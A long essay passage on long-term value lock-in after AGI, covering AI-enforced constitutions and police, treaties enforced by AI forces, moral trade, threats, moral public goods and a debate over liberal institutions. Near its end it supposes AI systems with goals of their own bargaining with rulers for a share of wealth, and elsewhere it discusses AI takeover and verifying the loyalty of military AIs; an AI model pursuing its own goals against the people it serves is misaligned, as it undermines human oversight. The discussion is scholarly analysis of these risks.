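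A weakness in this part of the argument is that an AGI from the first year might not understand a dispute in year 5,000 about kinds of minds that nobody had imagined when it was made. The institution could teach it enough to follow the dispute, but the teaching might also change its judgement. The method works best in a world where unexpected things no longer happen. It would also preserve the founders' mistakes along with their intentions, so they would need to know from the start how to give an AGI the right goals.

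The institution must also deal with threats from inside. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who could desert them. An AI army and police force could obey the constitution instead of any person, and could watch for people trying to build forces that didn't obey it. Revolutionaries would then have no soldiers they could persuade to change sides.

None of this requires a dominant power. A small country could store its constitution, train its interpreter and automate its police, but a stronger neighbour could still invade and destroy every copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore claim only that an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it and gave it the means to defend itself. MacAskill similarly begins his summary by assuming a global hegemon, which could be a country, a company, an allied coalition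 or a world government. A coalition could fill that role only while its members stayed.

MacAskill also describes two ways values could be locked in without a single dominant power. A country might keep a stable share of world power and lock in its own institutions, or several countries might sign a treaty that AI systems enforce. Each party would need to verify that all the military and police AIs in every member country were loyal to the treaty, which would take a much better understanding of how an AI's internal workings produce its goals than anyone has now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that such a treaty could continue even if every party came to regret it.

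### What makes an effect last

In a 2025 essay, MacAskill responds to the view that the effects of present choices, other than human extinction, will "wash out" over long periods. He looks for cases of what he calls persistent path-dependence, where history could easily have gone another way, the effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change how good we should expect the distant future to be.

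He prefers the term because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody could leave, whereas rulers might be able to change their society but never want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for this by defining lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature will turn out. On their definition, a society could be locked into an endless cycle of boom and bust, even though it kept changing. Similarly, a world led by the United States and one led by China might both change enormously over a million years but end up in different places.

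MacAskill also questions whether extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, there would still be about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space. On those figures, the chance that our region would stay empty is at most a quarter. Someone who wants to prevent human extinction is therefore mostly judging which civilisation would be better, and calling an AI takeover bad requires the same kind of judgement. It would be odd to trust such judgements in these two cases and dismiss them in all others.

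### Greater control and less disruption

Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* that advanced technology, especially in a society of uploads, could remove nearly all the obstacles that stopped earlier emperors from keeping their societies as they were. Those emperors died, and the next generation had different values. The emperors also couldn't watch everyone, and floods, famines and shortages upset their plans. The obvious evidence against lasting effects is that little has lasted so far, but that evidence comes from societies that faced these obstacles.

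MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, the regime might have gone on indefinitely. A ruler who didn't want to live forever could design the next generation to share his values. He might not need surveillance, because citizens would sincerely approve of the government. A democracy could make a similar mistake if parents and companies all made new minds that agreed with the morality of the day. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If morality advances the same way, designing our successors could stop that progress.

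People might also alter their own minds. A believer could make their faith immune to any evidence, and make themselves never want to undo the change. Even people who aren't fanatics might face strong social pressure to prove their loyalty by making some opinion unthinkable to themselves.

Control of this sort would last longer in a world with fewer shocks. MacAskill expects invention to slow as people run out of things to discover, until at "technological maturity" there is essentially nothing left to invent. No new weapon or industry would then threaten whoever was in charge. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid blunders and natural disasters. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

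Karnofsky thinks technology is much less likely to remove rivalry, since governments of uploads could still attack and threaten one another. He suggests rivalry might still end if one power got far ahead and became dominant. It might also end without a dominant power, if the great powers divided up the galaxy and promised not to trespass, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

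### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruling group doesn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can expect to stay in power for ten years. In that time it finds a way to stay for another twenty, and then for forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

How well this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If better tools halve that chance from each period to the next, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10 percent per period, the government is sure to fall eventually, but it still has about a 35 percent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years, longer than any state has existed.

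MacAskill thinks values could already have begun to be locked in. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries. If the country came to lead in AI and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future in a direction they liked. But they couldn't have foreseen any of this, so the example gives more support to the idea that influence can last than to the idea that anyone can plan it.

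Rulers would have many reasons to try to lock in their values. During very rapid technological change, surveillance might seem necessary to stop terrorists, and it would also protect the government. Leaders who expected to live for thousands of years would have a selfish interest in the distant future. Even unselfish people might think it reckless to risk a later fascist takeover. MacAskill points to the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which killed about 200,000 people in an effort to wipe out the Cathar sect. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

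### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with an even chance of each. The variance is:

100² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500

Now suppose that events this century will change the chance of the good future to either 79 percent or 21 percent, and that these two results are equally likely. The variance in 2100 would be the same in both cases:

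100² × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 1,660

That is about a third lower. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but a single century would have made a great difference to a future that might last billions of years.

MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't derive the figure, so it is best read as a summary of his opinions about how likely AGI is this century, how likely people are to use it to entrench themselves, and how well that would work. Someone could accept every mechanism he describes and still halve the figure because they expect AGI to take much longer.

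Knowing that variance has fallen also isn't enough to decide what to do. We might know that the distant future depends on which country writes a treaty, but have little idea which country's version would be better in a million years. The choice of country would then fail MacAskill's third condition, because it would have a lasting effect but wouldn't change how good we should expect the future to be.

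### Objections to permanent values

Hanson reviewed *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. He agreed with most of the book but thought MacAskill confused two scenarios, one where a power with stable values takes over the world and another where competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. He also denied that immortality would lead to a takeover or to stable values. He argued that immortals could still compete with one another, that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change what they value, and that software constantly decays even though it never dies.

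This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would keep its values simply because it could live forever. It is weaker against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who describe an institution that deliberately keeps an original copy and checks later versions against it. No city has done anything like that. Hanson also doubts that an AGI's values would sit in a separate part of its mind that learning doesn't change. If he is right, the institution would have to rely more on its original copies, which might understand the world less and less.

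Hanson thought the takeover itself was unlikely, as he had in his debate with Yudkowsky. He added that even a power that ruled everything Earth's civilisation had settled would probably meet aliens in about a billion years, so nothing would last forever. But a billion years is roughly 200,000 times as long as recorded history, which is close enough to forever for most purposes.

Another objection comes from a comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's short post about the essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The commenter couldn't see how one culture could dominate many star systems, since messages would take years to arrive and each system would drift in its own direction. This is probably true of cultures that need regular contact to stay alike. But colonies with copies of the same constitution and the same AI interpreter could stay alike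 without exchanging messages, as Millidge noted of copies of a supermind.

Hanson's strongest point may be his objection to MacAskill's way of preventing lock-in. In his book, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates its values before doing anything irreversible. To keep the debate open, he would consider international rules that stopped any one country from becoming too populous. He acknowledges the paradox that people would need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson answers that a body strong enough to limit competition between countries could also lock in everyone's values, and would probably do so much faster than competition would. Like the specialist singleton in Grace's reading group, it could stay harmless only by choosing not to use most of its power. MacAskill could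 reply that unrestricted competition is also dangerous, because the most aggressive ideology might eliminate the rest. Both dangers look real, and which is greater depends on how easily countries could conquer or outgrow one another without the rules.

### Four kinds of world

A world with one power can be fixed or open to change, and so can a world with many.

| Powers | Values and institutions | Example | What could change it |
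|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fixed | A world government whose AI enforces a constitution that nobody can amend | A fault in the AI, or a stronger alien civilisation |
| One | Open | A world republic whose citizens can revise its laws in every generation | Leaders who decide to entrench themselves |
| Many | Fixed | Permanent treaties, settled ownership of space or a stable competitive equilibrium | A discovery that makes attack easy or rewards a new way of life |
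| Many | Open | Independent states that compete, argue and copy one another's reforms | A conquest, or a treaty that nobody can leave |

MacAskill thinks a world with one power is particularly likely to become fixed, because no competitors push it to change. He also expects bad results if that power is a dictator, because people who fight their way to sole control are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. But a dictator might give up power or think carefully about how to use it, so even a world dictatorship might not be permanent.

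The many powers in a fixed world could have bound themselves by treaty. Suppose five powers agree that none may ever create a new kind of mind without the consent of the other four, and AI forces in each country enforce the rule. A thousand years later, all five governments might want to change it, but if their predecessors had made the treaty impossible to amend, the AI forces would stop them. This would be lock-in by consent, although no one living under it had consented. Like the strictest of the treaties that Assadi considers, the arrangement might also come close to being a singleton.

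Ownership of space would also become permanent if star systems stayed easy to defend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that defenders could surround a system with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. The first owners could then keep their stars indefinitely, like Hanson's colonists who stayed put, so the method of handing out stars would matter a great deal. If the first to arrive could keep what they found, the groups with the fastest rockets at the time would own nearly everything, and if stars were auctioned, the richest bidders would. People might design a fairer procedure, but any mistake in it would also be permanent.

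Permanent borders determine who has power where, but they don't by themselves fix anyone's values. An owner who could never lose a star might still change its laws every decade. Values become fixed only if the owners also live forever without changing their minds, design heirs who agree with them, or hand power to an AI that enforces their wishes. MacAskill cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime does.

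In a stable competitive equilibrium, nobody has chosen the values or signed an agreement to keep them. Karnofsky describes a galaxy of beings who do little except work, fight and gather resources, much as in Bostrom's "all work and no fun" scenario. This future would be as predictable as one planned by a dictator, at least once new technology had stopped changing which way of life was most competitive.

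Karnofsky contrasts this with "true dynamism", in which the future stays open and unpredictable, perhaps because people have taken deliberate steps to preserve diversity and even some randomness. He warns that openness may be hard to keep, because an open society could choose lock-in in any year, and a few years under leaders who want lock-in might be enough to make it permanent. Even a 0.1 percent chance of lock-in each year would leave an open world only a 37 percent chance of still being open after 1,000 years.

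### Ten societies instead of one

The same arithmetic applies to the survival of a good society. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of collapse every year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose there are ten such societies, and that the collapse of one has nothing to do with the fate of the others. The chance that at least one lasts is:

1 − (1 − 0.37)^10 ≈ 0.99

The chance that all ten last is:

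0.37^10 ≈ 0.00005, or 0.005 percent

With only one society, people would face a 63 percent chance of losing everything. If there were ten, at least one good society would almost certainly survive, though it is even more likely that at least one would be lost. This arithmetic underlies Bostrom's worry about relying on a single society.

On average, 3.7 of the ten would survive, the same 37 percent as before. Someone who values good societies in proportion to their size should therefore be indifferent between one large society and ten that are each a tenth as large, if nothing else differs. The advantage of ten is that the survivors could resettle the territory of those that collapsed, or at least preserve the knowledge of how to live well. The calculation applies equally to bad societies. If ten cruel dictatorships each had a 37 percent chance of lasting, at least one would almost certainly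 last.

Having more societies helps much less over longer periods. A single society would have about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years, and the chance that at least one of ten would survive is still only about 0.05 percent. To last for millions of years, the societies would need to reduce the yearly danger, as in lock-in escape velocity, or replace lost societies faster than they were lost.

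The most doubtful assumption is that the societies' risks are independent. If part of the yearly 0.1 percent risk comes from disasters that would destroy all ten societies at once, each society still has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but the other figures change a good deal.

| Part of the risk that all ten share | At least one lasts | All ten last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.005% |
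| One tenth | 90% | 0.01% |
| Half | 61% | 0.4% |
| All of it | 37% | 37% |

Neighbouring societies share a lot of dangers. Disease could spread through trade, and a persuasive but ruinous ideology could spread through books. If one society invented a weapon like Bostrom's black balls, it might use it on the other nine. A collapse can also help the survivors, who may learn from their neighbour's mistakes or take over its land. But if they gain the land by conquest, the number of societies falls, and those that remain have fewer chances.

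The tools of lock-in could make the problem worse. If ten countries relied on the same AI system to interpret their laws, its hidden faults would affect all of them. A permanent treaty among the ten would likewise bind them all to any bad clause it contained.

Societies around distant stars would be safer from one another's wars and diseases, but would find it harder to rescue each other or resettle lost colonies. They might still all fail in the same way if every colony started with a copy of the same faulty AI.

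## From 2025: whether trade, compromise and liberal institutions would lead to good outcomes

A world of many powers could avoid war, tyranny and collapse and still turn out much worse than it could have. Its inhabitants would disagree about what is valuable, and nobody could make them all pursue the same goals. How good their future is would depend partly on what they could gain by bargaining with one another.

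### Moral trade

*Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), describes bargains that people can strike because their moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Neither would have made the sacrifice just for the other's cause, but each thinks the agreement makes the world better.

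Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both might prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value the two donations together as much as a single $500 donation to their own side, and should accept the deal if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign.

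Such bargains require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating meat in secret. She could check now and then, or he could put money in escrow. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord thinks this is the harder problem, since no contract can establish what someone would otherwise have done. The problem could be even harder between great powers, because a government might announce a plan it never had to be compensated for dropping it.

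Moral trade is already common among legislators, who exchange votes on the bills they care about most, but it is rare among the public. In the 2000 American election, some websites let Al Gore supporters in safe states swap votes with Ralph Nader supporters in swing states. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to one main party against donations to the other and send the money to charities instead. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

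### Why people might not come to agree

Trade would matter less if everybody eventually wanted the same good things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that this is unlikely. It is part of a series on making good futures better, in which a "mostly-great" future means one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is roughly how things would go in the luckiest one in 10,000 cases.

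MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 percent, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 percent of the value it could. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing every risk to survival would add 2 percent of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent. The figures are personal estimates and depend on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous society would already have most of that value will find disagreement much less worrying.

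People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people to get what they prefer can both support building a hospital. But with enough wealth and technology, they might want to create completely different kinds of minds. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start from the same place are still close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

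Past moral progress is limited evidence that agreement will continue to grow. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the major wars. Some agreement also came from pressure, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the American government. People who suffered discrimination could also protest and go on strike. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital workers designed never to complain.

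Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but their moral advice would help only if their clients wanted it and followed it. If there are objective moral truths, they might seem so strange that people would ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions seem unlikely to reach exactly the same view. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences were best and what kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently.

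This argument works better against complete agreement than against partial agreement. Forethought thinks a mostly-great future is more likely to come from trade between a minority with good values and everyone else. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value from less than 1 percent of what it could be to 5–10 percent.

### When trade is enough

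Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if they agreed about very little.

People with different aims can sometimes use the same resources, too. If one group valued bliss and another valued wisdom, they might create a society that was both blissful and wise. Forethought calls such a combination a "hybrid good". It could give each group much more of what it values than dividing the resources would.

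Trade achieves less between groups whose values are linear in resources (they value each extra galaxy as much as the last) and who don't care when they get the resources. If two religions each want as many galaxies as possible for the worship of their own god, one can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. Groups with similar views can have less to trade than groups with very different ones. Either religion might find it easier to trade with environmentalists, who want particular places left alone.

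If two such groups each control half the galaxies, even a perfect hybrid good can at most double what each has, by giving it the equivalent of the other half. To gain a hundredfold this way, a hundred groups would need to find something nearly ideal for all of them.

### Threats

The ability to bargain also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gave her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

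Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage if terrible things are much worse than good things are good. As an invented example, suppose people use 99 percent of all resources for good ends, and each of those percentage points is worth 1. They use the last percent to carry out threats, which are worth minus 100. The total is minus 1, slightly worse than an empty universe.

Forethought therefore reaches different conclusions for different moral views. If the value of good things has an upper limit, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future even if some threats are carried out, but probably not if bad things count much more heavily than good things. If value can increase without limit, the result is uncertain even if bad things don't count much more heavily. People with good values may also be more willing to give in to threats than to make them, and could lose most of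 their resources that way.

Forethought says it hasn't studied threats closely, and that researchers have published little about them because publicity could make them more common. It is also unsure whether any legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. In a multipolar world, such a system would have to distinguish extortion from deterrence, because a ban on all threats would also forbid the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope will deter states from seeking dominance.

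A singleton could suppress threats within its domain more easily, and it would have no rivals there to extort. But if its aims were cruel, nobody would have anything to offer it in exchange for stopping.

### Concentrated power and indifference

People with good values can trade only if they own something. Suppose one person in a hundred would come to hold such values after reflection, and powerful people are as likely to as anyone else. If five people owned everything, the chance that at least one of them would come to hold these values would be about 5 percent, whereas with a thousand owners it would be almost certain.

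Dividing power isn't enough for a good outcome if the majority can forbid whatever it doesn't value. A minority might care most about creating new kinds of minds, and a majority might ban such minds out of mild distaste. The minority would then have no use for the resources it gained by trade. The timing of a bargain also matters, because people may be happy to give up distant galaxies for comfort at home while they are poor, but may want the galaxies as well once they have every comfort.

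If nobody cared about doing good, self-interest might still produce a fairly good future. The world became much richer even though few people were trying to enrich it. But selfish people have little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and they might create miserable digital servants. Wealth may not make them much more generous. By Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5 percent return would give them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that.

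### Moral public goods

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests that even quite selfish people might pay for moral public goods if enough of them acted together. These are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, but that each has too little incentive to pay for alone. Reducing poverty in distant countries may be an example.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with one unit of resources. A unit is worth 1 to its owner if he spends it on himself. If he gives it to the shared cause, it is worth 0.01 to every person, including him.

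| What people do | Value to each giver | Value to each person who keeps his unit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps | – | 1 |
| One person gives | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Everyone gives | 10 | – |
| All but one give | 9.99 | 10.99 |

Nobody gives alone, because they would give up something worth 1 to them for something worth 0.01. But if all 1,000 give, each gets 10. So people can gain by giving together to a cause that matters only a little to each of them, provided it matters to enough people, in this case more than a hundred.

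The method works best for people with linear values, who gain least from hybrid goods. In a larger example, Forethought imagines ten billion people with $100 trillion between them. Each values simulations of himself five billion times as much as a good that everybody values. Neither a single ruler nor ten billion people acting separately would spend anything on the shared good. If the ten billion people could coordinate, they would spend $99 trillion on it.

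A voluntary contract, the obvious way to coordinate, may not work. If the contract takes effect only when all 1,000 people sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If 900 signatures are enough, everyone would rather be among the 100 who don't sign. With advanced technology, someone might even alter their own mind to stop valuing the cause, and then honestly refuse to pay for it.

Forethought concludes that the best arrangement is probably to distribute power widely and have governments that can tax people to fund causes they vote for. It warns against leaving everything to individuals or to millions of independent polities.

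### Many powers compared with one

In the example with 1,000 units, a selfish ruler who owned all of them would get 1,000 by keeping them and 10 by giving them away, so he would keep them. Ten equal dictators would each get 100 by keeping their share. If all ten gave everything away, each would get only 10, so they would have no reason to agree to that. Dividing the world among a few rulers therefore doesn't help. A world republic could tax all 1,000 people and give each of them 10, but it would be a singleton.

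A few large democracies could do nearly as well. Suppose there are two, with 500 citizens each. If one of them taxes each of its citizens 1 for the shared cause, each of them gets a benefit worth 5. Both countries therefore have a reason to impose the tax, whatever the other does. With twenty countries of 50 citizens each, a country acting alone would return only 0.5 to each of its citizens, so the countries would need a treaty.

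These calculations leave out any effect of the tax on a country's strength. A country that imposed the tax alone might fall behind its rival, as in Bostrom's 2004 argument.

The result also depends on what people want. If they tire of personal luxuries as they get more of them, a ruler might spend more on the shared cause than many people acting separately would, because he has only one person's wants to satisfy. For several plausible patterns of diminishing returns, many people acting together would still spend the most, but there are exceptions. People today often seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to charity, however much good it does. If that continued, neither coordination nor the distribution of power would affect how much was spent on the shared cause.

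People might also agree on the wrong cause, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively or keeping vast regions of space empty. If someone values his own nation's benefit a hundred times as much as humanity's, he would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. A world of nation states might therefore fund national causes even if everyone in it cared somewhat about universal ones.

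Forethought mentions that evidential cooperation in large worlds might lead even a dictator to be generous. If the universe contains many distant agents who reason as he does, his decision to support a widely shared cause is evidence that they will support it too. He might then act as though a great many others would match whatever he gives. The distribution of power on Earth would then matter much less, but he would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that the distant agents exist.

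### Agreements that cannot wait

MacAskill wants people to avoid irreversible decisions until they understand more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that waiting can rule out some bargains. People will agree to these only while they don't know who will benefit, just as they can insure each other against fire only before they know whose house will burn down.

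Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each. Suppose also that both care about multiples, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as valuable as going from 100 to 1,000. If a power's chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is then worth the same to it as a guaranteed amount of:

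10,000^p

With even odds, this is only 100 units, a fiftieth of what the agreement offers. As one side pulls ahead, it will ask for more.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9,100 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

The leader would accept an equal division until its chance of winning reaches about 92 percent. Once the leader is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to share. Forethought argues that an early agreement would also be good for other people, because it would preserve more variety and leave more chances for moral trade.

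The calculation depends heavily on the powers' attitude to risk. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to sign. The agreement also divides everything between two countries, so the rest of the world might get nothing, as it also might if one power won a race.

Enforcing the agreement is the main difficulty, as it is for the treaties Assadi considers. The two sides could try to grow at the same pace, so that neither gained a decisive lead. Each could also install AI systems that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement. Or they could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter both. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these measures would work.

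Private individuals could make similar deals about what they might learn. Suppose Ava would care much more about having resources if objective moral truths turned out to exist, while Ben would value resources equally either way. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI arbiter they both trust concludes that such truths exist, and that Ava will pay Ben otherwise. If many people made such deals, more resources would go to those who wanted to act on whatever the truth turned out to be.

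### The case for waiting

People who sign early may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about share markets, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A small number of insiders became extremely rich. Someone might similarly sell his claim to a distant star because he can't imagine any use for it, and if machines did all the work by then, he could never earn it back.

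People may later see that they reasoned badly, or that their moral views were mistaken, when they signed an agreement. This is a more serious worry than regret over losing a bet, which is not a reason to forbid betting. Forethought suggests several safeguards. The law could stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10 percent of their future claim, or require them to show that they understood the agreement. The parties could let a later AI model cancel the agreement if its terms were unwise given what people could have known at the time.

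Waiting is easiest to defend for agreements about how to use resources, since better moral understanding might change those. It is much harder to defend for agreements about how to divide them, because delay favours whoever is about to win. A treaty that guaranteed both powers a share, but let each decide later how to use it, would allow for both concerns.

### Goldstein and Salib's defence of liberalism

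In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that people should worry less about choosing the right future and more about keeping institutions that can find it. They define liberalism as market economies under democratic government. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who recognised real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee that wages would rise and that democracies would respond by creating welfare states.

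The comparison is encouraging, but industrial economies still needed workers, and an economy run by machines might not.

Goldstein and Salib think markets are useful partly because prices reveal what people want, including preferences they couldn't put into words. An AI planner could process far more information than the Soviet planners did, but it would still have to get that information from people. Under ideal conditions, no planner could improve on a market's outcome for one person without making someone else worse off. Real markets fall short of this because of monopolies, harm to third parties, difficulty bargaining and short-sightedness. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining easier, and think people who live for thousands of years would plan further ahead.

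Democracy gives leaders a reason to serve the public. A dictator who needs a thousand supporters can buy each of them a mansion, but a president who needs fifty million votes will do better by building roads and funding science. Voters can also remove a bad government peacefully, even if they don't know which policies would be best. People with different values can compromise through elections and rights. Goldstein and Salib concede that the traditional argument that democracy pools the knowledge of many voters may weaken if technology makes each person's predictions very accurate.

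They are sceptical of plans for a long reflection. An economy growing 3 percent a year becomes more than 350 times as large in two centuries, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before anything changed much would have to stop growing. If reflection means open debate while life goes on, they think liberal societies are already doing it.

They also question MacAskill's goal of "viatopia", a society able to steer itself towards a near-best future. By his later definition, its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best future. Suppose a well-meaning group could seize power with a 20 percent chance of reaching that level, while liberal institutions would certainly reach 45 percent of the best future's value. The coup would be the only route to viatopia, but its expected value would be 10 percent. The example shows that one shouldn't simply maximise the chance of passing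 a threshold, though MacAskill doesn't say in his definition that one should.

### AI voters and owners of stars

Goldstein and Salib expect markets to adapt to AI more easily than elections would. If an AI only serves its owner, the law can punish the owner for what it does. If an AI has goals of its own, Goldstein and Salib would give it legal rights and duties. But if every AI could vote, someone could win an election by buying enough computers and filling them with loyal voters. They would deny a vote to AIs that merely serve a human, and perhaps limit the others to a fixed fraction of all votes. Governments could also restrict copying, or require new minds to vary randomly in their political views or to hold basic liberal values. Many such rules would have to be in a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

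For outer space, Goldstein and Salib prefer clear private holdings of moderate size to common ownership or equal shares for everybody, even if the first to arrive keep what they find. They expect trade to move resources to whoever values them most, and governments to break up companies that become too powerful. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, but their companies don't dominate those industries today.

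The American government could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because the company was within its reach. A government would find it much harder to break up the holdings of an owner who was several light years away and could defend them with few resources. Trade also moves resources to those who can pay the most, and who can pay the most depends on who owned the resources at the start.

An owner who wants every star for himself might not sell at any price. Goldstein and Salib reply that even such owners can gain from specialising. One civilisation could develop better engines and another better computers, and both would benefit from exchanging them, because the universe's expansion puts more galaxies out of reach every year. This is a good answer to the claim that such owners would have nothing to trade. But it applies mainly while there is something left to invent, and it doesn't mean that the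 stars would go to people with better values.

### Their answer to lock-in

Goldstein and Salib point out that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make it harder to create one. People in a liberal society can already make contracts and pass laws that last as long as they choose, so it is unclear why they would want AI to make an agreement permanent.

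These safeguards mainly limit a government's power over its own citizens. A democracy could outgrow the rest of the world without breaking any of its own rules, and foreigners couldn't vote against it. Even without a dominant institution, permanent treaties and settled ownership of space could also lock in important features of the future.

The remedy for AI voters could be a form of lock-in. A permanent constitution that required every new mind to have liberal values would resemble the democracy MacAskill describes, in which all new minds agree with the morality of the day. Random variation in their political views would carry less of this risk.

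Goldstein and Salib also doubt that lock-in matters much for their argument, since markets can give people what they want even if everyone is selfish. They admit that lock-in is more worrying if a good life consists of something other than satisfied preferences, such as pleasure or friendship. It is also more worrying for anyone with neither money nor a vote, such as farmed animals, because a perfectly efficient market with unchanging values could keep factory farms open forever.

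### Their answer to disempowerment

Goldstein and Salib argue against the fear of gradual disempowerment. If machines replaced most workers, most voters would demand redistribution rather than let themselves starve, and the money they received would keep them important as customers. They also argue that a state funded by taxes on AI would differ from one funded by oil. Oil states often own the oil and need few people to sell it, but citizens might own the AI systems and could refuse to pay taxes or switch off the machines.

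This threat might be weaker than a strike. Workers who strike withhold skills that the police can't simply take over, but a machine may work just as well for whoever seizes it. Goldstein and Salib say that if one company owned all the AI, a democratic majority could easily take it over. That is reassuring only while the majority controls the government, because a ruler who didn't need the majority could take the citizens' machines in the same way.

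Their argument therefore relies on votes continuing to count, but one of the theories they use gives a reason to doubt this. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a promise by the rich to the poor. When revolution threatens, the rich can offer to pay more tax, but the poor expect them to stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor a vote makes the promise believable, because the vote is hard to take back. If AI police made revolution hopeless, the rich would have less reason to grant the vote and less to fear from abolishing it.

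Goldstein and Salib answer that cheap new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to governments. Democracy would then depend for its protection on something like Bostrom's vulnerable world, which could be worse than the danger it guards against. They also suggest that AI systems might have goals of their own and bargain with rulers for a share of the wealth. This might protect the AI systems, but it would help humans only if their interests happened to coincide with those of the AI systems.

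They argue more convincingly that writers on disempowerment pay too little attention to who owns the AI. A few companies might own all of it, or nearly everyone might own cheap systems. Redistribution could spread ownership, because people who received money could buy shares or machines.
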